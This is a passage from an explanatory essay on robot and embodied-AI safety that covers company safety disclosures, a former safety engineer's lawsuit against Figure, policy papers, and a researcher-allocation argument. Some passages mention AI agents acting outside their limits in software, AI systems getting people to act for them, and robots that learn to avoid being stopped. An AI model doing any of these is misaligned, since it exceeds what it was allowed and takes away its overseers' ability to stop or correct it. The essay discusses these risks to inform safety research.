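Google DeepMind publishes more than most companies about how its robots judge danger, including the ASIMOV benchmarks and a safety report on Gemini Robotics 2. It also warns that its models' ability to stop for people is not safety-rated. Its developer documentation makes users responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, which is the hardest part of the problem.

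Agility Robotics is more open about mechanical safety, including how an early Digit would fall when it lost its connection. Physical Intelligence's paper on π\*0.6 mostly reports how often the robot succeeds and how quickly it works. A buyer could learn a lot from each company's account but couldn't use the three to compare the robots' safety, because the companies measure such different things.

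A lawsuit against Figure shows why outsiders might want more than a company's own account. In January 2025, Figure announced a centre for humanoid safety led by Robert Gruendel, an experienced robot safety engineer. It fired him that September, and in November he sued in federal court in California. In his complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after his most direct safety warnings. He says he told executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

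Gruendel also alleges that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors who then funded the company. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false.

These are one side's claims in a legal dispute and don't establish that Figure's robots are more dangerous than others. Force measurements from an independent laboratory could settle the question about fractures. The allegation about the safety plan would be harder for outsiders to check, because a company can drop an unpublished commitment without its customers knowing. If the allegation is true, investors got more information about safety than the people who would work beside the robots.

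### Robots in policy research

*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers a much wider range of harms than the developers' frameworks. It divides the risks into physical, informational, economic and social. For example, a home robot could injure someone, record private conversations or replace a paid carer. Perlo and colleagues analyse policies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and conclude that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars can't deal with all of these risks.

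They recommend mandatory testing and certification, clearer rules on liability, and plans for large economic and social effects. Mandatory testing would be difficult to introduce soon because a regulator would need a test that can measure rare harm. Liability rules don't depend on such a test, since they apply after an injury, but they have to specify who pays. If a restaurant fine-tunes a serving robot and it scalds a guest, the restaurant, the robot's maker and the model's developer could each blame the others.

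The paper shows that robot safety has reached a leading machine-learning conference, but this part of the field may be small. Three of the paper's four authors, Perlo, Robey and Barez, also worked on *Beyond alignment* (Robey et al., 2026), a nine-author paper on layers of protection for robots.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives robots much less prominence. Its eight sections on risks cover criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs, and human autonomy. None is devoted to robots, although some of the risks could involve them. The lack of a robot section reflects the report's focus on general-purpose AI as well as its authors' priorities.

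### The case for giving robots less attention

Alignment researchers may have good reason to give robots little attention. The most serious recent evidence of AI agents acting outside their limits comes from software, including the Hugging Face breach, whereas the worst injury in the humanoid incidents described earlier was four lost teeth. Even the Physical AI Safety Institute accepts that today's most advanced AI systems could more easily get people to act for them than control a robot.

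Robots also spread more slowly than software. A company can release a new language model to millions of people in a day, but it has to build, ship and repair each robot. Governments and researchers may therefore have more warning before robots become common. Methods designed for current VLA models could be out of date by then, especially if general-purpose agents take over more control of robots.

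Safety research can also make robots more capable. Alt and colleagues acknowledge that better monitoring, interpretability and evaluation could speed up development. They think a careful research agenda and selective publication can keep safety ahead of capabilities, but have not yet shown that this works. Robots that fail less often would also sell better, so some safety research could bring more of them into homes before researchers have solved the remaining problems.

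The main reply is that a research field takes years to build. The institute expects the remaining obstacles to general-purpose robots to be overcome within years rather than decades, and it wants trained researchers in place before companies deploy the robots widely. Most alignment researchers wouldn't need to change subject. If almost none work on robots now, a few dozen would be a large increase.

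A simple model shows why the size of the existing field matters. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers on a problem adds the same benefit. The value of one more researcher is then roughly

$$\text{marginal value} \approx \frac{I}{n},$$

where $I$ is the importance of the problem and $n$ is the number of people already working on it. Suppose language-model safety is 20 times as important as robot safety, with 1,000 researchers on the former and 20 on the latter. One more researcher is worth 20/1,000 = 0.02 on language models and 1/20 = 0.05 on robots. The extra person would do more good working on robots, even though the problem is much less important.

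If 500 roboticists are already doing equivalent work, $n$ for robots is 520 and the value of one more researcher falls to about 0.002. That researcher would then do ten times as much good working on language models. All these numbers are invented, but they show that where an extra researcher does more good can depend on whether roboticists' safety work counts as a substitute for alignment research.

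Existing robotics research mostly covers collisions and excessive force, and roboticists are better placed than alignment researchers to do that work. Much less work exists on robots that learn to avoid being stopped, so a few alignment researchers could make more difference there than by designing another collision filter.
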